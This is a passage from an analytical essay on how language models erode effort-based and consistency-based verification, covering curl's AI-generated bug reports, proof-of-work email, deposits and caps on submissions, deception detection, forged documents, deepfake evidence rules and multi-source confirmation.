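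Clients on Freelancer.com turned to records of finished work when proposals became less useful, but these records are a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible traits explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. In the later period of their study, 84% of the freelancers who applied had never won a job on the site, although they sent only about a fifth of the proposals. Newcomers can show a portfolio, but a model or another person may have made the samples.

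References are more promising because someone other than the applicant has to stand behind them. In a trial by Kessler and Sara Heller, randomly chosen young people received a letter of recommendation from their summer-job supervisor, and the letter raised their employment by 4.5% over the next year. This shows that references help applicants, but not that employers chose better people. Kessler argues that it doesn't matter whether the supervisor used AI to write the letter if the supervisor stands by it. But as the tenancy frauds show, the employer also has to check that the supervisor exists, using contact details that did not come from the applicant.

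**First-choice signals.** An applicant can write "you are my first choice" in forty cover letters without giving anything up. If a central body gives each applicant only two signals of special interest, an applicant who sends one to an employer can't send it to another. Since 2006, the American Economic Association has run a scheme like this for economists seeking jobs. Applicants can still apply as widely as they like, which a cap on applications would prevent.

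Language models can't produce more of these signals, but a person with several accounts could get extra sets, so the organiser must check identities. The signals also don't show ability. Applicants may waste signals on employers who would never hire them, or send them where they think a signal will help most instead of to their favourites. Employers can also misread the lack of a signal. An applicant with two signals and forty applications has to leave 38 employers without one, so an employer who rejects everyone who didn't send a signal will turn away many people who would gladly take the job.

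## Using effort to limit how many claims arrive

An employer reading a cover letter treats effort as evidence about one applicant, but effort can also protect a whole submission channel, even if nobody looks for signs of it. When a complaint, grant application or bug report takes hours to prepare, few people send one without a good reason, so a small staff can read them all. The effort then works as a rate limit, a cap on how many items a sender can submit in a given time. Few organisations chose this limit, and many may not know that they depend on it.

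### Proof of work for email

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so cost doesn't limit how many arrive. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) describe the argument that spam can therefore make money even if one recipient in a million responds. Charging for email would change that, but they estimate that a charge of one cent per message would total $91 billion a year.

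Laurie and Clayton explain that in 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to use computing time instead. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle for each message, and the recipient accepts only messages that come with a solution. Most people's computers have time to spare, so the puzzle should be little burden to them, while a spammer sending millions of messages runs out of computing time.

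This is called proof of work, and Hashcash is a prominent version. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the date with a trial number, then runs the result through a function that scrambles it into a string of ones and zeros. If the string doesn't begin with enough zeros, the computer tries another number. Nobody knows a way to predict which numbers will work, so finding a string that begins with k zeros takes about 2^k tries on average, or about a million for 20 zeros. The recipient can check the answer with one calculation. Each extra zero doubles the sender's work without adding to the recipient's.

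The main objection is that some senders have far more computing power than others. Suppose the puzzle takes an ordinary computer ten seconds, which limits it to 8,640 messages a day. A spammer who controls 10,000 hijacked computers can still send 86 million a day, using electricity that other people pay for, while someone with a phone a tenth as fast waits 100 seconds to send one message. CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* considers hijacked machines fatal to the idea. *Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work* summarises the argument that any puzzle hard enough to make spam unprofitable would also harm legitimate senders.

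Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes using existing spam filters to decide which messages require the sender to solve a puzzle. This spares most honest senders, but the filter's accuracy then limits how well the system works.

Language models don't weaken computational proof of work. A model can write a thousand emails in the time a person takes to write one, but each email still needs its own million tries. The time people spent writing was also an accidental proof of work, and language models remove almost all of that effort.

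The checker can't restore the limit by asking for more writing, either, because a longer report takes longer to read, whereas a harder puzzle takes the recipient no extra effort to check. Requiring ten pages instead of two would add a fraction of a cent to the cost of a machine-written report and perhaps half an hour to the time needed to check it.

### The flood at curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on its security reports for years. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) says curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a small team has to find out whether it is real.

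In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, paying for confirmed vulnerabilities reported through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. By the start of 2024 it had received 415 reports and confirmed 64 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities. Another 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. The other two-thirds were neither, but Stenberg says the rubbish was usually easy to spot and rarely wasted much time.

Language models made worthless reports look better. In December 2023, Stenberg received a neat, detailed report with a proposed fix that looked better than most people's first attempts. He read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the reported flaw, and closed the report that afternoon after a series of confused replies from the sender. A May 2025 report included output from a debugging tool. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), the output was fake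 and described a function that did not exist.

In the first half of 2025, curl received about two reports a week, of which about 5% turned out to be genuine. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) classed about 20% as "AI slop", or careless machine-written reports, and suspected that AI had produced some of the others. Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Some members of the seven-person team had perhaps three hours a week for all their work on curl.

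Reports kept arriving faster. In one week that December, twelve came through HackerOne and the team confirmed none of them, though Stenberg (2025) adds in *Daniel's week, December 20, 2025* that some good ones came by email. Stenberg had already asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Public ridicule helped a little, but banned users could open new accounts the next day.

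The bounty ended on January 31, 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. At the same time, curl moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code. Fewer reports came in February, but GitHub's tools for handling them were poor, and on March 1 curl returned to HackerOne without the rewards.

The reports came back too, but they were much better. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, says almost every report involved AI. By late May the team was receiving more than one a day.

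The share of confirmed reports had recovered, but the team's workload had not fallen. If the team received about 3.5 reports a week in 2025 and seven a week in the spring of 2026, the number of unconfirmed reports rose from about 3.3 a week to about six. Each confirmed report took even more work, because the team had to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory.

In July 2026 curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month to rest. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) then announced an early release for October because of one serious flaw, the first that curl had rated "high" since 2023. An AI scanning service run by Anthropic had found it. The same release fixed more than twenty lesser vulnerabilities. A team that ignored machine-written reports would have left its users exposed to the flaws those reports identified.

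Later in October, about ten reports arrived each day for several days (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*). Even at the low estimate of 1.5 hours per report, handling them would take about 15 hours a day.

In November Anthropic's scanner sent 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sorts them into five confirmed vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three that were not bugs and one that had the problem backwards. Only four were worthless, but few were confirmed as vulnerabilities, partly because curl had raised its standard for what qualifies. On December 5 another 25 findings were waiting, which the team had put off until after its next release (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, December 5, 2026*).

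By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as its bounty had produced in almost seven years. The comparison is rough because the 81 include flaws that people found by any route, but the flood of reports clearly contained a lot of useful information.

### Money, models and other projects

Stenberg suspects that curl attracted junk reports largely because it paid for reports. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and someone who produced a report in minutes lost almost nothing if it failed.

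But other projects paid bounties as well. HackerOne compared curl with similar programmes over the year before curl's bounty ended. Reports to curl rose sharply, while those to Ruby, Node.js and Rails, also widely used open-source projects, stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Money alone can't explain the difference. Reports can also surge without a bounty. At a conference in early 2026, someone from a project that had never offered one told Stenberg that its security reports had risen by 600%.

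The other projects may also have fared worse than HackerOne's comparison suggests. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) says that more than 30 reports arrived between December 15 and January 15, more than the team could handle. Briefly's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* puts the usual number at six or seven a month. OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports Node.js, describes all 30-odd reports as invalid. An annual trend could easily hide a burst in the last few weeks of a year, so HackerOne's comparison and Node.js' account may both be right. Node.js responded by accepting HackerOne reports only from people with a good enough record there.

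Ending the reward also can't explain why reports to curl both doubled in number and improved in the spring, although it might have reduced the number of bad ones. In April 2026, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. A change in curl's rules could hardly have affected all of them, so better models are a more likely cause. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, notes that reports now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job.

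Money probably still attracts bad reports, even with better models. Google's bounty for its open-source software pays between $100 and $31,337. In March 2026, Google began demanding stronger proof because many AI-generated reports described impossible attacks or trivial bugs (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). This didn't solve the problem, and on October 1 it stopped taking most new reports until 2027 because automated submissions had risen significantly and the vast majority were invalid (Poireault, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). That same month, curl paid nothing for reports and received mostly accurate ones. The two may define a valid report differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

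Curl's maintainers were short of time throughout, first because they had to disprove false reports in 2025 and then because they had to sort and fix true ones in 2026. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid for curl's rewards, ran into the same shortage. It used to spend 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as saying it paused new submissions because AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them.

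### Choosing a new limit

When effort no longer happens to limit how many claims arrive, an organisation can set a limit deliberately. The simplest way is to remove any reward for sending claims. A grant agency can't do that, because its channel exists to give out money. Other options are a deposit refunded to honest senders, a non-refundable fee, a lottery to choose which claims staff read, or a cap on how many each person can send.

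A deposit serves as the penalty in the earlier formula for when forging is profitable, but the checker collects it in advance and doesn't need a court. Suppose a bounty pays $500 for a true report. A gambler spends 10 cents on a machine-written report with a 1% chance of being right, while a researcher does $100 worth of work for a 40% chance. If 90 of every 100 reports come from gamblers and 10 from researchers, about 4.9 will be true, which is close to curl's rate of true reports in 2025.

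Here is what each can expect to gain or lose on one report:

| Rule | Gambler | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| $500 reward and no limit | +$4.90 | +$100 |
| Reward with a $20 deposit, refunded if the report is true | −$14.90 | +$88 |
| Reward with a $20 fee that nobody gets back | −$15.10 | +$80 |
| Reward, but a lottery picks one report in ten to read | +$0.40 | −$80 |
| No reward | −$0.10 | −$100 |

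If each check takes three people an hour, at an assumed $50 an hour each, checking 100 reports costs $15,000, or about $3,060 for each true one. The deposit deters the 90 gamblers, leaving ten reports, of which four are true. Checking those ten costs $1,500, or $375 for each true one. The deposit also loses roughly one true report that the gamblers would have found by luck.

The deposit can be much smaller than the cost of a check. Any deposit above $4.95 makes the gamble a losing one. To fund all the checking from forfeited deposits, a checker would need to charge $250, and then the researchers would lose money and leave as well.

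A deposit deters only people who know their odds are poor. Stenberg thinks many reporters sincerely believe they are helping because AI companies' marketing has misled them. Someone who thinks their worthless report has a 90% chance of success will gladly pay a $20 deposit, and will learn they were wrong only when they lose it.

A $20 deposit would also have done little about the flood of reports in 2026. A sender whose reports are right 15% of the time earns an average of $75 per report from a $500 reward and loses an average of $17 to the deposit, so they would keep sending reports. A deposit of about $90 would stop them, but the checker would miss one real vulnerability for every six or seven reports it avoided reading.

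Refunding deposits also causes arguments, because the organisation that keeps the money decides who was right. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports described a real bug that the team didn't consider a vulnerability. If those reporters lost their deposits, curl would be charging people for finding real bugs. Since curl no longer pays rewards, even a careful researcher would expect to lose money by reporting bugs.

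Stenberg has rejected both deposits and entrance fees, at least for now. Stenberg called a refundable fee a rather hostile step for a project that tries to be open to everyone, and said neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting one. When the bounty ended, Stenberg added that charging people in many countries is complicated and that refunds and disputed payments would create more work. A fee would also keep out some people who had found real flaws. Most of these objections are about administration and would matter less to a court or journal that already takes payments. The risk of excluding people applies anywhere, since $20 means much more to a student in a poor country than to a security company.

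A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each true one. Senders would make money only if more than half of their reports were true. At curl's 2026 rate of true reports, they would lose an average of about $7 per report.

Lotteries give the staff complete control over their workload, but they can drive out researchers instead of gamblers. In the table, a one-in-ten chance of being read makes the researcher's $100 of work a bad investment, while the gambler still makes a small profit. Gamblers can also send more entries. A lottery does less harm if it comes before the work, for instance if a grant agency draws from one-page outlines and asks only the winners for a full application. Lotteries are a bad idea for vulnerability reports, because researchers have to find a flaw before they can report it, and some of the unread reports will describe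 real flaws. With 70 reports a week and 15% of them true, reading a random half would miss about five vulnerabilities a week.

Caps rarely hinder honest senders, because few of them have much to send. In October 2026 curl cut the number of proposed code changes a contributor can have open at once to two. A cap on open items is better than a monthly quota in one respect, because a sender who has reached it can't submit another item until the staff have dealt with an earlier one. However, senders can get around a cap by opening extra accounts, just as they can with first-choice signals, and a cap does nothing when many different people each send one report.

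None of these limits gives the staff more time to deal with true reports. Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked people to submit flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*) accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, and he keeps the serious ones private for that reason. Publication spreads the work in each report among more people but doesn't reduce it. A month later, volunteers were picking up the public reports and sending fixes. By then curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, which was a record (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, November 21, 2026*). Many of the newcomers had help from AI, and Stenberg was spending more time reviewing their work.

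## Checking that a story and its documents agree

Someone reading a claim can compare its parts with each other. An insurer might receive a claim for a laptop stolen from a hotel room, with a written account, a receipt, the hotel bill and an email to the manager. If the receipt is dated after the theft, something is wrong.

Liars used to find it hard to keep a story and its documents consistent because every new detail has to fit all the earlier ones. A story with five details has ten pairs that could conflict, and a story with twenty has 190. A liar has to invent the details, remember them and make every document match. An honest claimant doesn't have to do any of this because real events mostly agree with each other.

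A language model removes most of the work of keeping a false story consistent if the claimant can answer questions in writing or prepare answers in advance. It can use the whole story when it writes each document and each answer to a follow-up question. It may still make mistakes, but the claimant can also use it to check for contradictions before the insurer does.

Honest people still get dates wrong, so some of their claims fail a consistency check. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and 90% of the honest claims pass. If 30 of the false claims used to pass, the insurer accepted 840 claims, of which 3.6% were false. If 95 of them pass now, it accepts 905, of which 10.5% are false. That is slightly worse than the 10% it would get by accepting every claim, and the check also rejects 90 honest claims while stopping only five false ones.

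### Interviews that make lying harder

An interviewer can ask questions that the claimant hasn't prepared for, or ask for the story in reverse order. Psychologists have built several such methods on the idea that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so a harder interview should trip up liars first.

In an experiment, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) questioned pairs of people separately about a lunch they said they had eaten together. Some pairs had, and the others had only agreed on a story. The liars were ready for the obvious questions but not for ones about the layout of the restaurant. By comparing partners' answers to unexpected questions, including drawings, the researchers correctly classified up to 80% of the pairs.

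Results across many experiments are more modest. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which interviews that add mental load reached 71% accuracy, against 56% for standard interviews and 50% for guessing. In the paper's own analysis of 3,653 computer models that classify statements as true or false, accuracy averaged 74.4%. Large language models did no better than much simpler methods. The researchers suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75% for any method that relies on words alone.

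Even that may be an overestimate, because only about 12% of the reviewed reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and only 24% of the models were tested on data from a separate source.

If an interview correctly classifies 71% of liars and 71% of honest people, and 100 of 1,000 claimants are lying, it will flag 71 liars and 261 honest people. A flag may therefore justify a closer look at a claim, but not a refusal to pay it.

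Another method asks for details that somebody could check, such as a card payment or the name of a waiter. Liars tend to avoid giving these. Loconte and colleagues calculate from the results of earlier studies that the method is about 60% accurate. But it usually counts the checkable details without checking them, so an invented waiter counts as much as a real one. Telephoning the restaurant to ask about the waiter is a different check, and probably a much better one. Language models make this difference more important because they can invent as many plausible details as anyone asks for.

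In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested what happens when a language model helps a liar. They had GPT-4 models rewrite 262 invented stories about personal events and left 243 true ones unchanged. Volunteers then rated how detailed each story was, because true stories tend to contain more detail.

| Version of the invented stories | True story rated more detailed than an invented one | Accuracy of a simple computer classifier |
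|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 64% |
| Rewritten to fool people | 50% | 63% |
| Rewritten to fool the classifier | 61% | 51% |

The rewriting reduced each judge's accuracy to chance, but only when the model had been told which judge to fool. For the classifier, the researchers gave the model a list of the words the classifier relied on most. A checker who changes the questions and keeps the scoring method private therefore has some protection, at least until liars work out the method.

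People's accuracy in this experiment was low to begin with, so it had little room to fall, and the honest stories stayed as their authors had written them. In practice, honest claimants use language models too, which could make the two groups even harder to tell apart. All the stories were also written, so the experiment can't show how a coached liar would handle an unexpected question in person.

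The 71% figure may not hold for a video call in which the claimant has a model open on the same screen, because the method depends on the claimant working out the answers alone. An interview by email gives up that advantage completely, even if the questions are unexpected.

### Questions about a person's past

Banks and government websites have often checked identity by asking personal questions, such as which of four streets the applicant lived on in 2009. They compare the answers with a credit file or similar record. An impostor can't change the file but may well have seen a copy.

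In 2015, years before ChatGPT, thieves used stolen personal data to pass identity questions on the US Internal Revenue Service's website. The agency eventually estimated that they might have obtained the records of about 724,000 taxpayers. Language models make it easier to assemble a stranger's life story from leaked and public records, but leaks had already removed most of the security these questions provided. A former address never changes, so one leak can make it permanently useless for checking that person's identity.

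The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) allowed these questions a limited role in its 2017 identity guidelines. The current guidelines, SP 800-63-4, published in 2025, prohibit them for verifying identity. An organisation can still ask for a name, address and date of birth to work out which person an applicant claims to be. To establish that the applicant is that person, it needs other evidence, such as a code sent to a confirmed address or a comparison between the applicant's face and the photo on an identity document. The guidelines are written for US federal systems, but a private company that relies on personal questions has the same problem.

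### Papers that match because one person made them

The false tenancy applications described earlier contained references, payslips and bank statements that supported each other. Image generators have made such matching sets easier to produce. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial models that can keep the same face, object or document layout across many pictures. Two photographs of the same damaged car may therefore agree because a model generated both from one reference image. The paper also cites Chinese press reports from April 2026 about fabricated company notices and altered images of identity documents.

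Expense claims are an obvious target because employers often accept a photograph of a receipt. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that AI-made receipts were about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found that September, up from none a year earlier. Like Goodlord's figures on tenancy fraud, this figure covers only what a vendor caught. It also doesn't measure how many employees would otherwise have altered a real receipt.

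A checker can add up the items on a receipt and confirm that the restaurant was open that day, but a forger can have a model do both before submitting the receipt. Comparing the receipt with the company's own card statement is a better test. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about payment screenshots, which cause losses when an accounts team accepts them without checking the transaction records.

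**False identities in hiring.** People using false identities can also get jobs with matching documents. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to 102 months in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get remote jobs by posing as Americans. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman kept the employers' laptops at her home, so the workers seemed to be logging in from the United States.

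KnowBe4, an American security training company, published an account of a similar hire in 2024. The company had found nothing wrong in four video interviews, a reference check and a background check. The background check was clean because it covered a real American whose identity the worker had stolen. The interviewers confirmed that the person on the screen matched the photograph in the application, but the applicant had supplied that photograph, which was a stock picture altered with AI. The company became suspicious only when the new employee's laptop began loading malware.

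The scheme Chapman assisted ran from 2020 to 2023, much of it before capable language models were widely available. It depended on stolen identities and an American address for the laptops, neither of which a model can generate. But models have reduced the skill such a scheme requires. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers who struggled with basic code and professional English had used its model, Claude, to pass technical assessments and then do the work.

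Nobody has a good count of false applicants. *AI deepfakes are testing HR's ability to spot fake evidence* (Dunham, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 6% of 3,000 job seekers admitted to posing as someone else in an interview or having someone pose as them. That 6% includes people who had a more capable friend take the interview, and it leaves out anyone who did not admit to impersonation. Gartner's figure of a quarter of candidate profiles being fake by 2028 is only a forecast.

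### Statistical checks on research data

A table of research results also has to be internally consistent, sometimes in ways its author hasn't considered. For instance, patients who see poorly before an operation will often see relatively poorly afterwards, and their ages should end in 7 about as often as in 3. Statisticians use such patterns to look for invented data.

Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare showed in 2023 that GPT-4 could produce a false clinical dataset on request. It invented results for hundreds of eyes and made one type of cornea surgery look better than another, although a real trial had found similar outcomes. Two specialists who examined the data at the request of the journal *Nature* found first names that didn't fit the patients' recorded sex, no relationship between vision before and after surgery, and too many ages ending in 7 or 8.

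These mistakes were quite easy to correct. In a follow-up published in 2025, Taloni and colleagues gave a customised version of a newer model detailed instructions on avoiding signs of fabrication. They concluded that it could make datasets that could pass forensic analysis. As with the rewritten stories, knowing the test helps the forger, and a model that can run code can keep revising its data until they pass a published test.

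Adding more tests doesn't catch a forger who runs them all in advance and submits a dataset that passes, and it wrongly flags more honest datasets. If a journal runs 20 independent tests and each wrongly flags 5% of honest datasets, about 64% of honest datasets will fail at least one. The tests are still worth running because some forgers are careless, but passing them is weak evidence that any patients were treated.

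A journal with serious doubts can ask for the records behind the table, such as appointment logs or files saved by a laboratory instrument. These help most when the researcher could not have edited them. A scan of the researcher's own notes helps less, because a model could have made it.

### When somebody calls the evidence fake

Courts already have a procedure for disputed documents, but the initial requirement is low. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item only has to produce enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognises the item is usually enough. The jury can then decide whether to believe the witness.

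Looking closely at an item doesn't help much in telling whether it is real. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, sorted 28 images, videos, recordings and texts into real and AI-made. Overall they did slightly worse than chance. They accepted too many fake images and recordings, and rejected too many genuine videos and texts. Legal training made no difference, and people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. A court should do better than this because it also hears where an item came from.

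Mach (2026) reports in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* that a California court dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* in 2025 after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted material it suspected AI had made or altered. The videos raised suspicion partly because the speakers showed so little expression, a flaw that better videos wouldn't have had.

**The proposed US rule.** The committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules has prepared a stricter procedure, Rule 901(c), but has not adopted it. The version published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has two steps:

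1. The party who calls an item an AI fabrication must present enough evidence to support a finding that it is one. Simply saying "deepfake" isn't enough.
2. If that party succeeds, the other side must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not genuine.

At the second step, a witness who recognises the item would not usually be enough, because a good fake can fool an honest witness. The draft covers text, pictures and recordings, and normally requires the challenger to give notice before the trial.

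In May 2026 the committee decided that the change wasn't yet warranted because courts had dealt with few such disputes. It kept the draft ready in case they became more common. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who had replied to a survey had faced a deepfake challenge.

The survey could count only the fakes that someone had challenged. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which prosecutors charged a person on the basis of fabricated recordings from an informant. The prosecutors later dropped the case, and the reason became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings. The committee learned of the case because one judge mentioned it in the survey.

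The committee discussed the draft again in October. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence. A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers openly AI-generated analysis that a party presents without an expert. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that, as of May, the rule was still more than three years from taking effect. For now, federal courts still apply the ordinary, low standard when someone claims a text message is fake.

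The main difficulty with the draft is deciding how much the challenger should have to show first. Someone who has received only a screenshot may be unable to prove it is false, because the original is on the other side's phone. In their study, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would ask the challenger only for a specific reason to suspect AI. That would help people who can't afford an expert, but it would also make it easier for a rich opponent to delay a case by questioning every photograph.

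The committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, has partly addressed this problem by suggesting a list of facts that could support a challenge, such as a missing original file, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held the item. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight facts concern anything a person could see or hear in the item itself.

As deepfakes become better known, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a real recording as fake. Lawyers call this the liar's dividend. Emily Hazlett, a Canadian litigator whom Mach interviewed, says most of the Canadian cases so far have been of this type.

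US courts can already limit unsupported suggestions that evidence is fake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message. The defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a court set aside a verdict after a lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the other side's videos were "manufactured".

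Canadian judges have similar advice. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that judges should weigh a claim of fakery against the rest of the evidence, without accepting it just because the technology exists or dismissing it outright. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage.

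Canadian law, though, presumes that an electronic record is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. Kelly Friedman, another litigator in Mach's article, points out that many deepfakes would meet this standard. A working phone stores a fake photograph as accurately as a real one.

### Records the claimant could neither see nor write

Agreement is still good evidence when the claimant had no chance to arrange it. Tracey Diamond, an employment lawyer whom Dunham interviewed, advises employers investigating a harassing text to look for it on both people's phones. The complainant can easily fake a screenshot but can't easily put the message on the other person's phone. If it isn't there, the sender may have deleted it, so Diamond also suggests looking for deleted files.

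The insurer should also get the claimant's full account before revealing any evidence. If the claimant sees the hotel's door-lock log first, a liar can adjust the story to fit, and a model makes that quick. Police interviewers use a more elaborate version called the Strategic Use of Evidence, in which they reveal what they know one piece at a time and watch for statements that conflict with it. It takes training to do well. In *Strategic Use of Evidence Training*, trainees practised on AI suspects and the skills carried over to people playing suspects, but the advantage over written instructions alone was not very robust.

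Suppose the insurer asks three questions about the hotel stay, each with four equally likely answers, and only the hotel's records show which is right. Someone who was never there has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three right, with or without a language model. An honest guest who remembers each fact 95% of the time will get all three right 86% of the time. So the questions should be about things guests remember, such as which floor they slept on, rather than the minute they came back from dinner. The questions also need to change often, or the answers will leak, as the answers to the old identity questions did.

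But a guest who really stayed at the hotel and invented only the theft will easily pass the check. Loconte and colleagues note that everyday lies often contain a false part inside a mostly true account, while most experiments use entirely invented stories. The record must cover the part that might be false, so checking the theft requires a log of who opened the door while the guest was out, not proof that the guest checked in.

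| Claim | What the claimant can write | A record to compare it with | How the comparison can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work dinner | Receipt and list of guests | The employer's own card statement | The employee paid in cash, or the dinner was private |
| A theft from a hotel room | Written account, receipt and emails | The hotel's door-lock log | The thief used the guest's key |
| A harassing message | Screenshot | The other person's phone | The sender deleted the message |
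| A remote worker's identity | CV, profile, photograph and referees' numbers | A photograph held by a former employer, whom the checker finds independently | Somebody at the former employer is helping |
| Results of a clinical trial | Table of patient data | Files saved by an outside laboratory | The laboratory tested real samples from the wrong people |

Most checkers can't look at these records whenever they like. A hotel won't give its door log to a stranger, and it may have deleted the log by the time a claim arrives. But an employer can check its own card statements without asking permission before it pays for the dinner.

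## Confirming a claim with several sources

When no record can settle a claim, a checker can ask somebody else, as journalists often do. While investigating Watergate in the 1970s, Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein of the *Washington Post* generally held back an allegation of criminal conduct until two sources had confirmed it. Many editors still want a second source before they publish anything damaging.

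Intelligence services grade the source and the report separately. In the system that NATO countries use, a letter from A to F grades the source's reliability, and a number from 1 to 6 grades the report's credibility. Only a report that other, independent sources confirm can get a 1. An unlikely report from a reliable source can therefore get a poor number, and a report from a source with a patchy record can get a 1.

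Both rules work only if the sources are independent, which is often the hardest thing to find out. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American defence intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from a single Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, cited four sources when he presented the claim to the United Nations. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that virtually all the information had come from Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled another of the four a fabricator.

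### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a source asserts a claim with probability p = 0.8 when it is true and q = 0.2 when it is false. An editor receives 2,100 tips, of which 100 are true, so the odds against any one tip are 20 to 1. The first source backs 80 of the true tips and 400 of the false ones, so the odds against a tip it backs are 5 to 1. Its support improves the odds by a factor of p/q, which is 4 here.

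A second independent source backs 64 of those 80 true tips and 80 of those 400 false ones, which multiplies the odds by 4 again. If n independent sources agree, they multiply the odds by (p/q)^n. Five sources multiply the odds by 1,024, from 20 to 1 against to about 51 to 1 in favour.

Now suppose that, with chance c, one operator controls all the sources and has them assert the claim whether or not it is true. The rest of the time, they are independent. If the claim is true, all n sources agree with chance (1 − c)p^n + c. If it is false, they agree with chance (1 − c)q^n + c. The odds therefore improve by a factor of

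[(1 − c)p^n + c] / [(1 − c)q^n + c]

With five sources and c at 0.01, all five confirm about 33 of the editor's 100 true tips and about 21 of the 2,000 false ones. The operator accounts for 20 of those 21, and honest mistakes account for fewer than one.

| Sources, all agreeing | Certainly independent | c = 0.001 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 13 | 5.0 |
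| 4 | 256 | 158 | 36 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 249 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 108 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 13 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

A one-in-a-hundred chance of common control hardly affects the value of a single source, but it removes about 97% of the value of five. At that probability, agreement is worth most with four sources and less with each additional source.

The decline happens because honest sources sometimes miss things, even when a claim is true. Twenty independent sources would all confirm a true claim only about 1.2% of the time, while an operator makes all twenty agree every time. When twenty sources agree, an operator is therefore almost as likely an explanation as twenty honest witnesses, and the operator would have backed the claim whether or not it was true.

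The formula assumes that the editor asked twenty people and all twenty said yes. An editor who searches X for people describing food poisoning finds only those who say they had it, so their agreement is expected and the formula doesn't apply as it stands.

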